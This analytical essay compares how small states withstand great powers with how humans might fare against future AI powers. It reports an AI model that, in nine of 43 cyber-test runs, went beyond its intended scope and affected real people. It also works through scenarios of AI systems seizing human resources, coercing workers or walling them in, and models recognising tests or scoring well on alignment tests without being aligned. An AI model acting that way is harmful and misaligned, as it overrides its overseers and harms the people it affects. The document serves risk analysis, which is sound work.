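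### Middle powers in 2026

In *The Future of the Liberal World Order* (2011), Ikenberry forecast that the foundations of the American-led order would survive the decline of American dominance. He later conceded in *Why the Liberal World Order Will Survive* that agreements on trade, arms control and human rights seemed to be weakening. The theory implies that a leading state that expects to decline should defend its rules, but by 2026 the United States was instead coercing its own allies. Its leaders may not have expected decline, or may not have planned that far ahead. Either way, the third premise looks less reliable.

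On 20 January 2026, during the dispute over Greenland, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that countries like Canada had always known the rules-based order was partly false, and that the strongest states exempted themselves when it suited them (Carney 2026, in *Davos 2026*). He said Canada had gone along with the fiction because American power also provided open sea lanes, stable finance and collective security, but that this bargain no longer worked.

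Carney wanted middle powers to bind themselves to one another. A country that negotiates alone with a hegemon has to take what it is offered, and competes with others in the same position to be the most accommodating. He proposed different coalitions for different issues, including Ukraine, critical minerals and AI. He also wanted to link the European Union with the Trans-Pacific Partnership in a trading bloc of 1.5 billion people. Canada had already signed 12 trade and security agreements in six months, joined a European scheme for buying arms, and reached new partnerships with China and Qatar. It also planned to double its defence spending by the end of the decade.

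Such coalitions depend on each member trusting the others to hold firm. Suppose a great power makes a demand of six countries, and each would lose 10 units by giving in. If at least five refuse, the great power backs down, and each country that refused loses 3. If fewer refuse, it punishes those that did, and each of them loses 15. A country is better off refusing if it expects four others to refuse, but better off giving in if it expects only two to. Regular meetings and public commitments can help by showing each government what the others intend.

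Events in the months around the speech gave evidence both for and against Carney's plan. Europe's joint response to the Greenland tariffs may have helped to end them. But on 24 January Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on Canadian goods if Canada made a trade deal with China, and Carney replied that Canada had no plans for a free-trade agreement with Beijing. Canada still sold most of its exports to the United States, and new partners could not quickly replace that market.

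Internationale Politik's *The Carney Doctrine Needs a Dose of Realism* (2026) called Carney's speech by far the best account by a Western head of government of how middle powers could respond, but argued that it needed more realism and honesty. Kirton (2026), in *Carney's Canada Is a Principal Power in a G7-Centred World*, questioned whether Canada is a middle power at all. If Kirton is right, Canada's example is less useful to weaker countries. Carney could offer partners energy, critical minerals and some of the world's largest pension funds, while many small states can offer a coalition little more than a vote.

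## When the weaker side cares more

A small state that cannot restrain a great power with rules can still make it fight. The small state may win the dispute even if it loses the battles, provided it has more resolve, meaning that it is willing to sacrifice more for what is at stake.

France held Indochina for more than sixty years with a local army of about 15,000. After 1946 it sent nearly 200,000 troops against the Vietminh, the Vietnamese independence movement, and lost. The United States later had 500,000 troops in Vietnam but withdrew. In *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, Mack (1975) asked why industrial powers with overwhelming military superiority kept losing wars like these.

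The guerrillas could not invade France or the United States, so neither great power was fighting for its survival. The guerrillas faced occupation, so for them the war was total. In a total war, a government puts fighting ahead of everything else. In a limited war, fighting competes with welfare spending and low taxes, conscripts see less reason to risk their lives, and the public is more likely to question whether the bombing is moral. Mack concluded that guerrillas can win without a battlefield victory if they avoid destruction and keep inflicting losses until their enemy's government can no longer get support for the war at home.

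The battle of Dien Bien Phu in 1954 involved only about 3 per cent of French forces in Indochina, but losing it destroyed the French government's political ability to continue the war. In Algeria, French troops broke up the rebels' network in the capital, partly by torture, and the rebels never regained the military initiative. France still granted Algeria independence in 1962. The methods used in the capital had helped turn French opinion against the war, though Mack thinks the costs to the French themselves mattered more.

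### A contest of endurance

Suppose a great power loses 2 units of resources in each month of a war, and a small state loses 10. The great power would accept losses of up to 30 units to take the small state's territory, and the small state would accept up to 200 to stay independent. The great power gives up after 15 months, while the small state could have held out for 20. The small state wins, although it has lost 150 units and the great power only 30.

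If both sides knew these figures in advance, the great power would not attack. It attacks because it expects to win within a few months, and Mack found this confidence typical of such wars. The confidence is sometimes justified. If the great power can destroy all organised resistance in three months, the small state's willingness to fight for 20 months makes no difference. And if the great power loses only 1 a month, it can last for 30 months and the small state gives up first.

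Mack acknowledged two such exceptions, Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, where Soviet troops crushed resistance before losses could build up. The Soviet Union also had a lot at stake, because a successful revolt could have spread to its other satellites.

Both cases also involved a dictatorship, which can hide its losses and silence critics. Mack accepted that this helps but argued that long limited wars divide any ruling group. He pointed to disputes within the Portuguese elite over its wars in Africa. In April 1974, after Mack finished the article, Portuguese officers tired of those wars overthrew the government, and Portugal soon left its colonies. But Portugal had fought for 13 years by then, so a small state facing a dictatorship may have to endure much longer.

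### Unequal wars since 1800

*How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) tests Mack's explanation against wars fought between 1800 and 1998. The study measures each side's strength as its population multiplied by the size of its armed forces. It then halves the stronger side's figure, because great powers have commitments elsewhere, and calls a war asymmetric if that side is still at least five times as strong.

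The stronger side won about 70 per cent of these wars overall, but the weaker side's share of victories rose from about 12 per cent in the first half of the nineteenth century to about half after 1950. Mack's theory does not explain this change, because the gap in power was large throughout. Arreguín-Toft also objects that great powers can care intensely about small places. Britain fought two small Boer republics in southern Africa from 1899 because it believed its hold on India depended on the sea route around the Cape.

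Arreguín-Toft's own explanation is the two sides' choice of strategy. A side using a direct strategy fights the enemy's armed forces, while one using an indirect strategy tries to break the enemy's will to fight. The indirect strategy is guerrilla war for the weaker side and, for the stronger side, what Arreguín-Toft calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, usually by harming civilians. If both sides use the same approach, nothing offsets the difference in power, but if they use opposite approaches, the war drags on and the stronger side tires of it.

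| Strategies of the two sides | Stronger side won | Weaker side won | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same approach | 76% | 24% | 2.7 years |
| Opposite approaches | 37% | 63% | 4.9 years |

Several coding choices weaken these results. Multiplying population by troops exaggerates inequality, so a state with just over three times as many people and soldiers as its enemy counts as the stronger side. The study also counts stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side. This probably inflates the recent rise in victories by the weak, because most wars unfinished in 1998 fall in the last period. Finally, the study classes some bombing campaigns as barbarism only if they continued after damage assessments cast doubt on their effectiveness, so a campaign's classification depends partly on whether it was failing.

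In a review titled *Arreguín-Toft, Ivan. How the Weak Win Wars*, Souva (2007) pointed out that terrain, technology and type of government influence which strategy a state chooses and may also affect who wins. Souva added that readers cannot tell from the published totals how often guerrilla war failed, which a government choosing a strategy would want to know.

Strategy also explains little of the rise in the weaker side's share of victories over time. Wars with opposite approaches rose from 5.9 per cent of the total in 1800–1849 to 22.2 per cent in 1950–1998. If the win rates in the table had applied throughout, this shift would have raised the weaker side's share from about 26 to 33 per cent, but the real increase was several times larger. Nationalism, cheap modern weapons and superpower patrons could plausibly explain the rest.

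Many of the weaker parties that won were also colonies or occupied peoples. They had already lost their independence and were fighting to get it back, so their victories are weaker evidence that resolve can prevent a conquest.

### Why threats from strong states fail

Resolve can also matter before any fighting starts. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects 210 cases in which a state demanded that another state change something and threatened force if it refused. The targets complied fully in 41.4 per cent of cases. The rate was 36.2 per cent when the threatening state spent more on its military than the target did, and 59.6 per cent when it did not.

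Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, explains this by the target's fear of further demands. Suppose a small state would lose 10 by giving up a strip of land, and 25 in the war that would follow if it refused. It should give up the land if the demand is the last one. But if conceding creates an 80 per cent chance of another demand that would take 30 more, the state loses 34 on average by conceding. War is then the better choice, provided fighting now would deter the second demand. A challenger could prevent the war by asking for less or offering compensation, but Sechser argues that powerful states tend to underestimate how much the target worries about its reputation.

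Strong states may also fail more often because they demand more. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* presents a formal model in which a challenger does not know how much its target will endure. A stronger challenger loses less if war breaks out, so it gambles on larger demands. Its threats fail more often, but it can still do better overall than a weaker state.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, doubt that targets fight to build a reputation. They think a target may refuse because it expects intolerable demands even if it concedes. In their survey experiment, Americans considered an imaginary dispute with China. When China was more powerful in the scenario, they found its threats more believable but its promises of restraint less believable. A record of restraint made the promises more believable. Citizens of a superpower may not react as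 a small state's government would, but the experiment supports the idea that a state's strength makes its promises harder to trust.

The dataset includes only explicit threats and misses governments that gave in to a hint, so these findings do not mean that small states usually defy great powers. A great power may also invade after its threat fails, as the Soviet Union did in Finland in 1939.

### Iceland and the Cod Wars

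Iceland's fishing disputes with Britain show that resolve can work with almost no loss of life. In the 1970s Iceland had about 220,000 people, no army and a handful of coastguard vessels. Fish provided most of its export earnings, while in Britain the waters around Iceland mattered mainly to a few ports, such as Hull and Grimsby.

Iceland extended its fishing limit from 4 to 12 nautical miles in 1958, to 50 in 1972 and to 200 in 1975. Each time, Britain objected and sent warships to protect its trawlers. From 1972, Icelandic coastguard boats towed a device that cut the trawlers' net cables, so the owners lost their nets and catch. British frigates and Icelandic patrol boats rammed each other. Britain could easily have sunk the coastguard's boats, but it was not willing to kill an ally's sailors over cod fishing.

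During Iceland's fishing disputes with Britain in the 1970s, its strongest threat came from ministers who warned that the country might leave NATO or close the American base at Keflavík. Losing the base would have hurt the whole alliance, so other members pressed Britain to settle. Leaving NATO would also have removed Iceland's own protection, but its voters were angry enough to make the threat believable. In February 1976 Iceland broke off diplomatic relations with Britain. An agreement that June let an average of 24 British trawlers a day fish inside Iceland's 200-mile limit for six months, after which they had to leave.

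Britain lost several thousand jobs in fishing and related work. The only person confirmed to have died was an Icelandic engineer, who was electrocuted in 1973 while repairing collision damage.

Iceland was also lucky in its timing. Many countries were claiming wider fishing zones in the mid-1970s, and Britain was preparing to claim 200 miles itself, so its legal objection was already weakening. The force of Iceland's threat to leave NATO also depended on the alliance's need to watch the Soviet navy. By the 2008 banking crisis, the Americans had left Keflavík, and Iceland had no comparable threat to make.

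### Finland and the Soviet Union

Finland faced an opponent that was willing to kill on a large scale. In autumn 1939 Stalin wanted to move the border away from Leningrad, which was about 30 kilometres from Finland. He demanded part of the Karelian Isthmus, islands in the Gulf of Finland and a naval base at Hanko, and offered a larger but much less valuable area further north in exchange. Finland offered smaller concessions. It feared that the Soviet Union would use the base to take over the country, as it did in the Baltic states the next year.

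The Soviet Union invaded on 30 November and set up a rival government of Finnish communists, which suggests that it now wanted the whole country. Finnish troops on skis cut off Soviet columns on the forest roads, while others held fortified positions on the isthmus. At the end of January 1940 Moscow dropped its puppet government and began dealing with Finland's actual government. A new offensive then broke through the Finnish line, and Finland made peace on 12 March after 105 days of war. It gave up about a tenth of its territory, more than Stalin had first demanded, and more than 400,000 people left their homes there.

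The war killed about 26,000 Finns and, by the estimate Sechser uses, perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers. These losses gave Stalin a reason to settle for part of the country, and so did British and French preparations to send troops. Finland's resolve kept it in the war long enough for those preparations to matter.

In June 1941 Finland joined Germany's attack on the Soviet Union. It retook its lost land and advanced well beyond it, into Soviet Karelia. It put about 24,000 civilians there in camps, where more than 4,000 died. In June 1944 a huge Soviet offensive drove the Finns back, and Moscow asked them to surrender. President Risto Ryti got German weapons by promising not to make a separate peace, and the army stopped the Soviet advance in July. Ryti then resigned, and his successor, Marshal Mannerheim, said the promise no longer applied.

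Under the armistice of September 1944, Finland returned to the border of 1940, gave up Petsamo in the far north, and leased the base at Porkkala. It also agreed to pay $300 million in reparations and to drive out the German troops. The Soviet Union wanted its divisions for the advance on Germany, and conquering Finland was no longer worth the effort. Finland kept its parliament, courts and elections, though it had to defer to Moscow in foreign policy for decades.

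*Finland Did Not Win*, a Substack essay, objects to using the Winter War as a story of successful resistance, arguing that Finland lost both its wars with the Soviet Union and thrived because of the realism it learned from defeat. The correction is fair, since Finland's later deference gave Moscow a reason to leave it alone. But deference alone had not saved Estonia. The fighting showed Moscow how hard Finland might be to occupy, much as Vietnam's revolt had shown the Ming before they accepted its tribute.

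More than 90,000 Finns died in the wars of 1939 to 1945, about one in forty. Estonia yielded in 1939 and 1940, but probably lost a larger share of its people to deportation, execution and service in both the German and Soviet armies. Giving way can therefore lead to deaths too, and a government may have to choose without knowing which course will lead to more.

### What winning cost

The weaker side usually loses far more people, even when it gets what it fought for. Finland's Winter War is unusual because the defenders lost fewer people than the attackers. The figures below are rough, and those for Algeria, Vietnam and Afghanistan include many civilians.

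| War | Dead on the weaker side | Dead on the stronger side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria, 1954–62 | At least 300,000 by most historians' estimates | About 25,000 French soldiers | Independence |
| Vietnam, to 1975 | About 1.1 million fighters by Hanoi's count, and up to 2 million civilians in North and South | 58,000 Americans and more than 200,000 South Vietnamese soldiers | Communist victory and unification |
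| Afghanistan, 1979–89 | Perhaps 1 million | About 15,000 Soviet soldiers | Soviet withdrawal, then civil war |
| Finland, 1939–40 | About 26,000 | Perhaps 127,000 | Independence, with about a tenth of the land lost |

In the earlier calculation, the small state won after losing five times as much as its enemy. In Algeria, the weaker side suffered at least twelve times as many deaths as the stronger side. Leaders who rely on their people's resolve commit them to similarly lopsided losses, and the people who die may not have chosen to fight.

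### When resolve does not help

Resolve works by making the great power lose more in a war than winning is worth, so the great power must have something to lose. France and the United States lost soldiers, money and public support. An attacker that could fight without risking its own people or dividing its public would have little reason to stop. Switzerland's plan to fight on in the Alps assumed that Germany would mind losing the troops and the rail tunnels.

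The attacker's aims also matter. A ruler who needs workers, taxpayers or willing subjects loses part of what he wants by killing them, but a ruler who wants only the land does not. After the Herero rose against German rule in South West Africa in 1904, German troops drove them into the desert and later held the survivors in camps. Tens of thousands died, probably most of the Herero people, and the colonial government took their land. Having more at stake did not save the Herero, who were fighting for survival while the Germans were fighting for a distant colony.

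Guerrilla war is especially vulnerable to an unrestrained attacker, because the fighters leave their families and farms within the attacker's reach. After Britain captured one of their capitals in 1900, Boer commanders were closely divided over whether to fight on. Arreguín-Toft reports that faith in British decency tipped the decision towards guerrilla war. Britain then burned farms and put civilians in camps, where as many as 28,000 Boer women and children died. Many thousands of black Africans died in separate camps. The Boers surrendered in 1902.

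Brutality can backfire, but only if someone, such as voters, allies or the attacker's own soldiers, can punish the attacker for it. French torture in Algeria helped turn opinion in France against the war. The Dzungars had no one who could punish the Qing emperor when he ordered their extermination, and their resistance had already convinced him that they were too dangerous to leave alive.

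## Whether humans could stay useful to AI powers or leave for a rival

An AI power is an AI system, or a group of them acting together, that no human institution could defeat or compel. Humans' safety might therefore depend on what such a power gained by leaving them in place. Some economists think even a vastly superior AI would benefit from trading with people, or at least from not taking everything they own.

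### Comparative advantage

The usual argument for trade is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain by trading even if one is better at producing everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 100 machine parts or do 20 repairs, while a person can make one part or do two repairs. The AI gives up five parts for each repair it does itself, while the person gives up only half a part. If the AI trades two parts for each repair, it saves three parts each time, and the person gets four parts an hour instead of making one.

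The gain exists because the AI's time is limited. *AGI will not make labor worthless* compares the AI to a highly skilled worker who might be the fastest person on an assembly line but cannot teach at a university while working there. The economist Noah Smith argues similarly in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that if computing power stays scarce, its owners will use it where it earns most and leave other work to people.

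But comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage. Suppose a person needs three parts an hour to live, and a new robot can do repairs for 0.6 parts each. Nobody will now pay a person more than that, so two repairs earn 1.2 parts. The person still gains by trading, since working alone would yield only one part, but cannot live on that. Similarly, horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but few owners found them worth feeding, and Europe now has about 90 per cent fewer horses than in 1890.

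In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Matthew Barnett guesses that human wages have a one in three chance of falling that low within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Barnett adds that people could still live well on dividends, welfare payments or charity. They could rely on that income only while somebody enforced their claims to it, and an AI power would not have to honour those claims.

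Comparative advantage also does not show that an AI would gain more by trading with people than by seizing what they have. It compares trade with no trade, and assumes that each side keeps what it has. In the original example, the AI buys two repairs for four parts instead of giving up ten, so trading with the person gains it six parts an hour. If the AI could use the person's land and electricity to make eight parts an hour, it would gain more by taking them. The same is true of small states that survive by being useful, but an attacker usually loses something by attacking them, while an AI power might lose almost nothing by attacking people.

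### Grace's ants

Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that humans do not trade with ants because they cannot tell ants what they want or promise to pay for it. This is a reply to sceptics, who often say that AI will not trade with humans because humans do not trade with ants. In Grace's view, ants could do plenty of work worth paying for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, driving other insects off crops, or leaving a kitchen when asked. Humans cannot get most of this by force, since killing a colony yields only dirt and crumbs. Grace estimates that a million ants eat about $3 worth of sugar a day and could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5. AI systems can talk to people, so they would not face the same communication problem.

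Grace is right that a huge gap in power does not by itself rule out trade. But communication helps only if the weaker side can do something the stronger side wants and cannot do more cheaply itself. Talking ants would be useful to us because we cannot build machines as small and cheap as they are, but an advanced AI could probably design machines to do anything people do for it. Grace accepts that people may eventually be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to us, but says this could happen long after AI becomes very powerful. People might have niche uses in the meantime.

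Even people with no useful skills could offer to keep out of an AI's way, just as ants could offer to leave a kitchen. But an AI would give them no more in return than the resources it would need to remove them.

### Thompson's four settings

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, asks when a superintelligent AI that doesn't care about human welfare would not take everything. In the model, the AI wants zinc to make paperclips, and humans own the zinc. Thompson considers four settings, each meant to be worse for humans than the one before.

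**Sanctions.** A human government can still punish an AI for theft, for example by fining it or limiting its electricity. The AI will trade rather than steal if it expects punishment, but humans will punish a theft only if tolerating it would harm them more than punishing it. If punishment does humans 20 units of harm, the threat is believable for a theft that does 50 units but not for one that does 10. This setting excludes AI powers because, by definition, no human institution can compel them.

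In a world with several AI powers, each can take what it likes from the people in its own area but not from its rivals. It can seize everything at once or take a moderate share each period. If it seizes everything, people move some of their production to a rival that takes less.

Let S be what the AI gets in the first period by seizing everything, s what it gets in each later period after doing so, and T what it gets in every period from moderate taking. The AI's patience is δ, a number between 0 and 1, which means that one unit in the next period is worth δ units now. Seizing everything is then worth

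S + δs + δ²s + … = S + δs/(1 − δ)

and moderate taking is worth

T + δT + δ²T + … = T/(1 − δ)

The AI holds back if moderate taking is worth at least as much as seizing everything. Multiplying both values by 1 − δ gives T ≥ (1 − δ)S + δs, which rearranges to

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

With S = 100, T = 30 and s = 10, this becomes 90δ ≥ 70, so δ must be at least about 0.78.

Under **a single lasting ruler**, one AI rules everyone and nobody can leave. The same condition applies, but now s is low because people who have lost everything have less reason to produce, or less ability to. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a bandit who settles in one place will tax people instead of taking everything, so that there is something left to take next year. The AI might even cap its share so that people would invest more. This gives it a reason to protect people's output,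 but not their freedom. Thompson accepts that the AI might behave like a rational slave-owner, providing food, healthcare and education only as far as this was profitable.

**Payment in advance.** In this model, the AI deals with humans only once, so it has no future takings to protect. Humans respond by producing only what they need to survive. The AI cannot steal goods that do not exist yet, so if it wants more, it has to pay first and wait. If the goods are worth E to the AI on delivery and ignoring humans is worth I, the AI will pay in advance when βE ≥ I, where β measures its patience over the wait. With E = 20 and I = 12, β must be at least 0.6. Thompson adapted this from Peter Leeson's work on precolonial west-central Africa, where traders advanced goods to producers they were strong enough to rob, and later collected what the producers owed.

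Thompson calls payment in advance the bleakest setting, yet in the model humans are better off there than under the lasting ruler, because they receive a full price and pay no tax. They get these terms because they can refuse to produce before the AI acts, a choice the model does not give them under the lasting ruler. A real AI power could respond to a refusal by withholding food or using violence, much as Germany used its control of rations in occupied western Europe. Refusing would also require billions of people to live at subsistence level until the AI agreed to pay.

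### When the land yields more without people

Thompson assumes that T is greater than s, so seizing everything always reduces what the AI gets later. The smaller the difference between T and s, the more patience the AI needs to hold back. The table shows this with S at 100 and T at 30.

The last column treats each period as a year and seizure as an investment. If the AI seizes everything, it gains S − T once and then loses T − s every year. Holding back is therefore better only if the AI could earn a yearly return of no more than (T − s)/(S − T) on that gain.

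| Yearly yield after seizure (s) | Patience needed (δ) | Highest return at which holding back pays |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.78 | 29% |
| 20 | 0.88 | 14% |
| 25 | 0.93 | 7% |
| 29 | 0.99 | 1% |
| 30 or more | No value is enough | None |

If s equals T, δ would have to be 1, but δ cannot be 1 in the model. If s is greater than T, the AI gets more from seizure in every period, so even a patient AI has no reason to hold back.

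This would happen if the land and energy that people use yielded more without them. The world has about a fifth of a hectare of cropland per person. Solar panels covering that area could produce roughly 10 kilowatts on average, enough to run several of today's most powerful AI chips. A person would then have to be worth more to the AI than those chips. An AI would probably build first in deserts and other places where few people live, so T could stay above s for years. The danger would grow as good sites ran out and machines took over people's work.

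Thompson argues that an AI would still want human labour because its own thinking has better uses than making zinc, such as interstellar engineering. This is the comparative advantage argument again, and it shows only that T is above zero. The AI could also use simple machines to make the zinc, which, unlike human workers, need no farmland.

Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans. It would have little reason to steal from them, but its industry might still do them great harm, and Thompson suggests that humans could pay it to do less harm. It is hard to see what they would pay with, since such an AI could already supply itself.

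Thompson also argues that an AI would be very patient, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. But even an immortal AI may prefer resources now if it can use them to produce more. If it could double its factories every year, its return would be 100 per cent, far above the 29 per cent limit in the table's first row.

An AI might also doubt that it will stay in control. A 30 per cent chance each year of losing its position would reduce δ to 0.7 at most, below the 0.78 needed in the original example. Thompson warns about myopic AI systems, which care little about the future. Some safety researchers have proposed building them because such systems would have less reason to resist being switched off. If Thompson's model is right, myopia could make an AI safer while humans can still control it and more dangerous afterwards.

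### Moving to a rival

Having several AI powers would help people only if they could leave, take something valuable with them and find a rival that wanted them. A ruler that is losing people can stop them from leaving instead of treating them better. About 2.7 million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, and its government responded by building the Berlin Wall. An AI power could probably guard a border much more effectively than East Germany did.

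What leaving would involve might depend on whether AI powers controlled territory. If they offered their services everywhere, people might switch by moving their money, data and work without moving house. If each power controlled its own territory, people who left would have to abandon most of the mines, farms and power stations, so the AI would lose less by driving them out. If what stayed behind raised s from 10 to 25, the patience the AI needed for restraint would rise from 0.78 to 0.93.

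Thompson suggests that a rival might take less because it is more benevolent or has little use for zinc. In the second case, it may also have little reason to take in the people who make zinc. Suppose a newcomer produces 12 units and needs 10 to live, so the rival can take at most two. If the land needed to feed and house the newcomer would yield three units without them, the rival does better to keep them out. If an AI no longer finds its people worth keeping, its rivals therefore probably will not want them either. Rivals might also agree not to compete for people.

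A benevolent rival would be much more useful. If even one AI power cared about people for their own sake, it might admit them at a loss, and the other powers would have to give better treatment to any workers they still needed. But rivalry also gives a power less reason to preserve what people in its territory could produce later, since it might lose that territory.

### What AI systems still need from people

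Today's AI systems would soon stop running without people. At the start of 2026, Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, proposed that forecasters watch for a "self-sufficient AI population", meaning AI systems that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. Such systems would have to maintain power plants, mine quartz, turn it into chips, and build and repair the robots that did this work.

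In the debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree about how soon AI could do without people. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain the current AI population. Forty million would be about one person in 200 worldwide, although those workers also depend on farmers, doctors and teachers. An AI's need for some people would not necessarily protect the rest.

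For now, the AI industry needs more skilled manual workers than it can easily find. *Millennials waiting on starter homes got more bad news Friday* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that American contractors who wire data centres, factories and offices added 80,600 jobs in the year to November 2026, while those who work on houses lost 27,800. In early 2026 pay was up 6.7 per cent on a year before at non-residential electrical contractors and 2.6 per cent at residential ones, the widest gap since at least 2000. In June, *AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck* (Killian, 2026) reported that the shortage of skilled workers could slow the building of data centres.

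AI agents can also hire people directly. On the marketplace RentAHuman, they can find people for physical tasks such as collecting a package or inspecting a shop. The site advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but having a profile doesn't mean getting work, and Parolari (2026) notes in *La inteligencia artificial llevaba años amenazando con quitarnos el trabajo* that the platform's figures are rather different from what its pitch suggests. Humans also still own the companies and the money behind this demand, so today's wages are weak evidence of how an AI power would treat its workers.

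Some workers are already helping to train their replacements. Komando (2026), in *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores*, reports that companies pay for these videos because robots cannot learn hand movements from the internet. Tom's Hardware's *AI lab offers free plumbing and HVAC repairs across three cities* describes a lab that repairs homes for free to record the work with wearable sensors. Each worker may gain by selling such recordings, even if together the recordings make everyone's skills less valuable.

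Researchers may become unnecessary sooner than electricians. In May, Clark (2026) wrote in *Automating AI Research* that a model might train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two, at least as a proof of concept with a less advanced model.

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population could exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. Lee argues that robots lack the touch and durability of human hands, and that it would take another 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to hundreds of millions of cheap, reliable robots. Chip factories also depend on know-how that their workers have never written down. Cotra replies that robots are limited more by their intelligence than by their bodies, and that companies have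 a strong incentive to train AI on the jobs that limit chip production.

Lee's main precedents, delivery robots and self-driving cars, spread slowly even after they worked. But delivery robots earned thin margins, and chipmakers have far more to gain from automation. Lee's point is stronger for the many scattered jobs that AI also depends on, such as repairing a cable in a crawl space or a machine at a remote mine.

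People could lose most of their leverage well before AI stops needing them. Lee accepts that an AI could direct unskilled people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, though it would still need tens of millions of people. Skilled workers would then be much easier to replace if they refused to work. Cotra is more worried about the point at which AI needs only a few thousand people, because it could coerce that many or find enough willing helpers, and a strike by everyone else would no longer stop it.

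## Whether protectors, law, deference or resistance would be open to humans

An AI power that had no use for human labour might still leave people alone. A legal order might restrain it, its training might make it protective, or it might expect to lose too much in a war. People can influence all three today because they own the chips, run the power stations and write the laws. They would have much less influence after power had passed to AI systems, so whether each strategy is open to them may differ before and after that point.

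### A legal order among AI systems

Matthew Barnett is more hopeful about the law, although he thinks human wages could eventually fall below subsistence. Among people, companies and countries, one party rarely holds more than 80 per cent of the power. Barnett therefore expects many AI systems with different goals and comparable strength. They would compromise and trade under a system of laws, because fighting is wasteful and any of them might lose. Those laws would develop from today's, so people would probably keep their property and could live well on their investments, even if AI systems came to own most of the world's wealth. Barnett put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover within 50 years at about 10 per cent.

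Companies and countries may be the wrong comparison. Power is far more concentrated among species than among companies or countries, and an AI could be copied a million times, which no company can do with its best employee. The waste of war also matters less to a party with a great deal to win. An AI that planned to expand into space might regard a war that set it back 50 years as a minor loss.

A more serious objection is that whoever controls the robots and weapons can rewrite the law. AI systems could keep enforcing contracts with one another but stop protecting human property. The Diet of the Holy Roman Empire similarly abolished most of its weakest members in 1803, and did so lawfully.

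Weaker AI systems might oppose dividing up what humans own, for fear of being next. Suppose one of them owns property worth 100 and would get 2 from the division. It should oppose the division if it thinks the precedent would raise its own risk of losing everything by more than two percentage points. But it has no such fear if the AI systems can draw a clear line between themselves and humans. In the nineteenth century, European governments respected one another's titles to land while taking land from peoples they did not count as states.

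The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein want to extend the law to AI systems before power shifts. They argue that humans and AIs with conflicting goals start out in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by disabling the other, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. Rights to own property, make contracts and sue would allow a long series of small trades, and an AI that attacked would lose all the later ones. A right not to be harmed would change little. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein is also open to giving AI systems citizenship in existing countries or a democratic state of their own.

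Salib and Goldstein concede that trade may one day stop benefiting both sides, though they expect the benefits to last longer than most people assume. They think that until then humans could resemble South Korea, which grew rich by trading with much larger economies. Critics reply that those economies could not manufacture new workers on demand, as AIs could. The critics also worry that property rights would give a hostile AI time to gather resources for an attack that is more likely to succeed.

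Humans might be the side that breaks the bargain with AI systems. If AI systems without votes acquired 95 per cent of all capital within a few years, governments would be strongly tempted to tax or confiscate it, and the AI systems could foresee this. Giving them votes would mean abandoning the rule of one vote per person, since an AI can copy itself. Legal rights for AI could reduce the danger as long as each side can still punish the other for breaking the bargain. Once humans lose that ability, their rights will depend on AI systems choosing to enforce them.

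### A protector that people train themselves

The protectors of small states had interests of their own, which is why the United States eventually left Iceland. People could choose an AI protector's aims. If its training worked, it would want to defend people for their own sake and would have no separate interest that might lead it to abandon them or take what they had.

Developers cannot yet tell reliably whether such training has worked. The danger is misalignment, in which a system has aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects all their behaviour and has gone unnoticed. It also lists limitations, including that the models may have stronger hidden capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a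 blog post about the document, notes that the company had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument in October for the evaluation group METR, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, but credited this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

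METR's reassurance gives little support to a plan that relies on AI protectors, because it depends mainly on AI systems having limited capabilities. A system strong enough to defend humanity against other AI powers would not be limited in that way. Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but a model's training may simply have taught it to do well on those tests.

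A protector might also harm people while doing its job. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. The testers had given it internet access, and Anthropic's safeguards for general-release models were off, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. But a protector fighting other AI systems would probably also need wide access and few restrictions.

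Having several protectors would help only if they did not share faults. If each of five protectors has a 20 per cent chance of being misaligned, and the chances are independent, all five will be misaligned in about one case in 3,000. If the same training method produced all five, so that either all or none are misaligned, the chance is one in five. Today's leading developers use similar methods and data, so the true figure would lie between the two.

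### An AI that refuses to conquer

Forethought proposes a narrower form of protection for middle powers such as Britain and Japan. They would use their present leverage to make the United States design its superintelligence to refuse to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still become far richer than everyone else, and would lose only the ability to conquer its allies, which it may not want much. In return, the allies would keep supplying it and leave its data centres alone.

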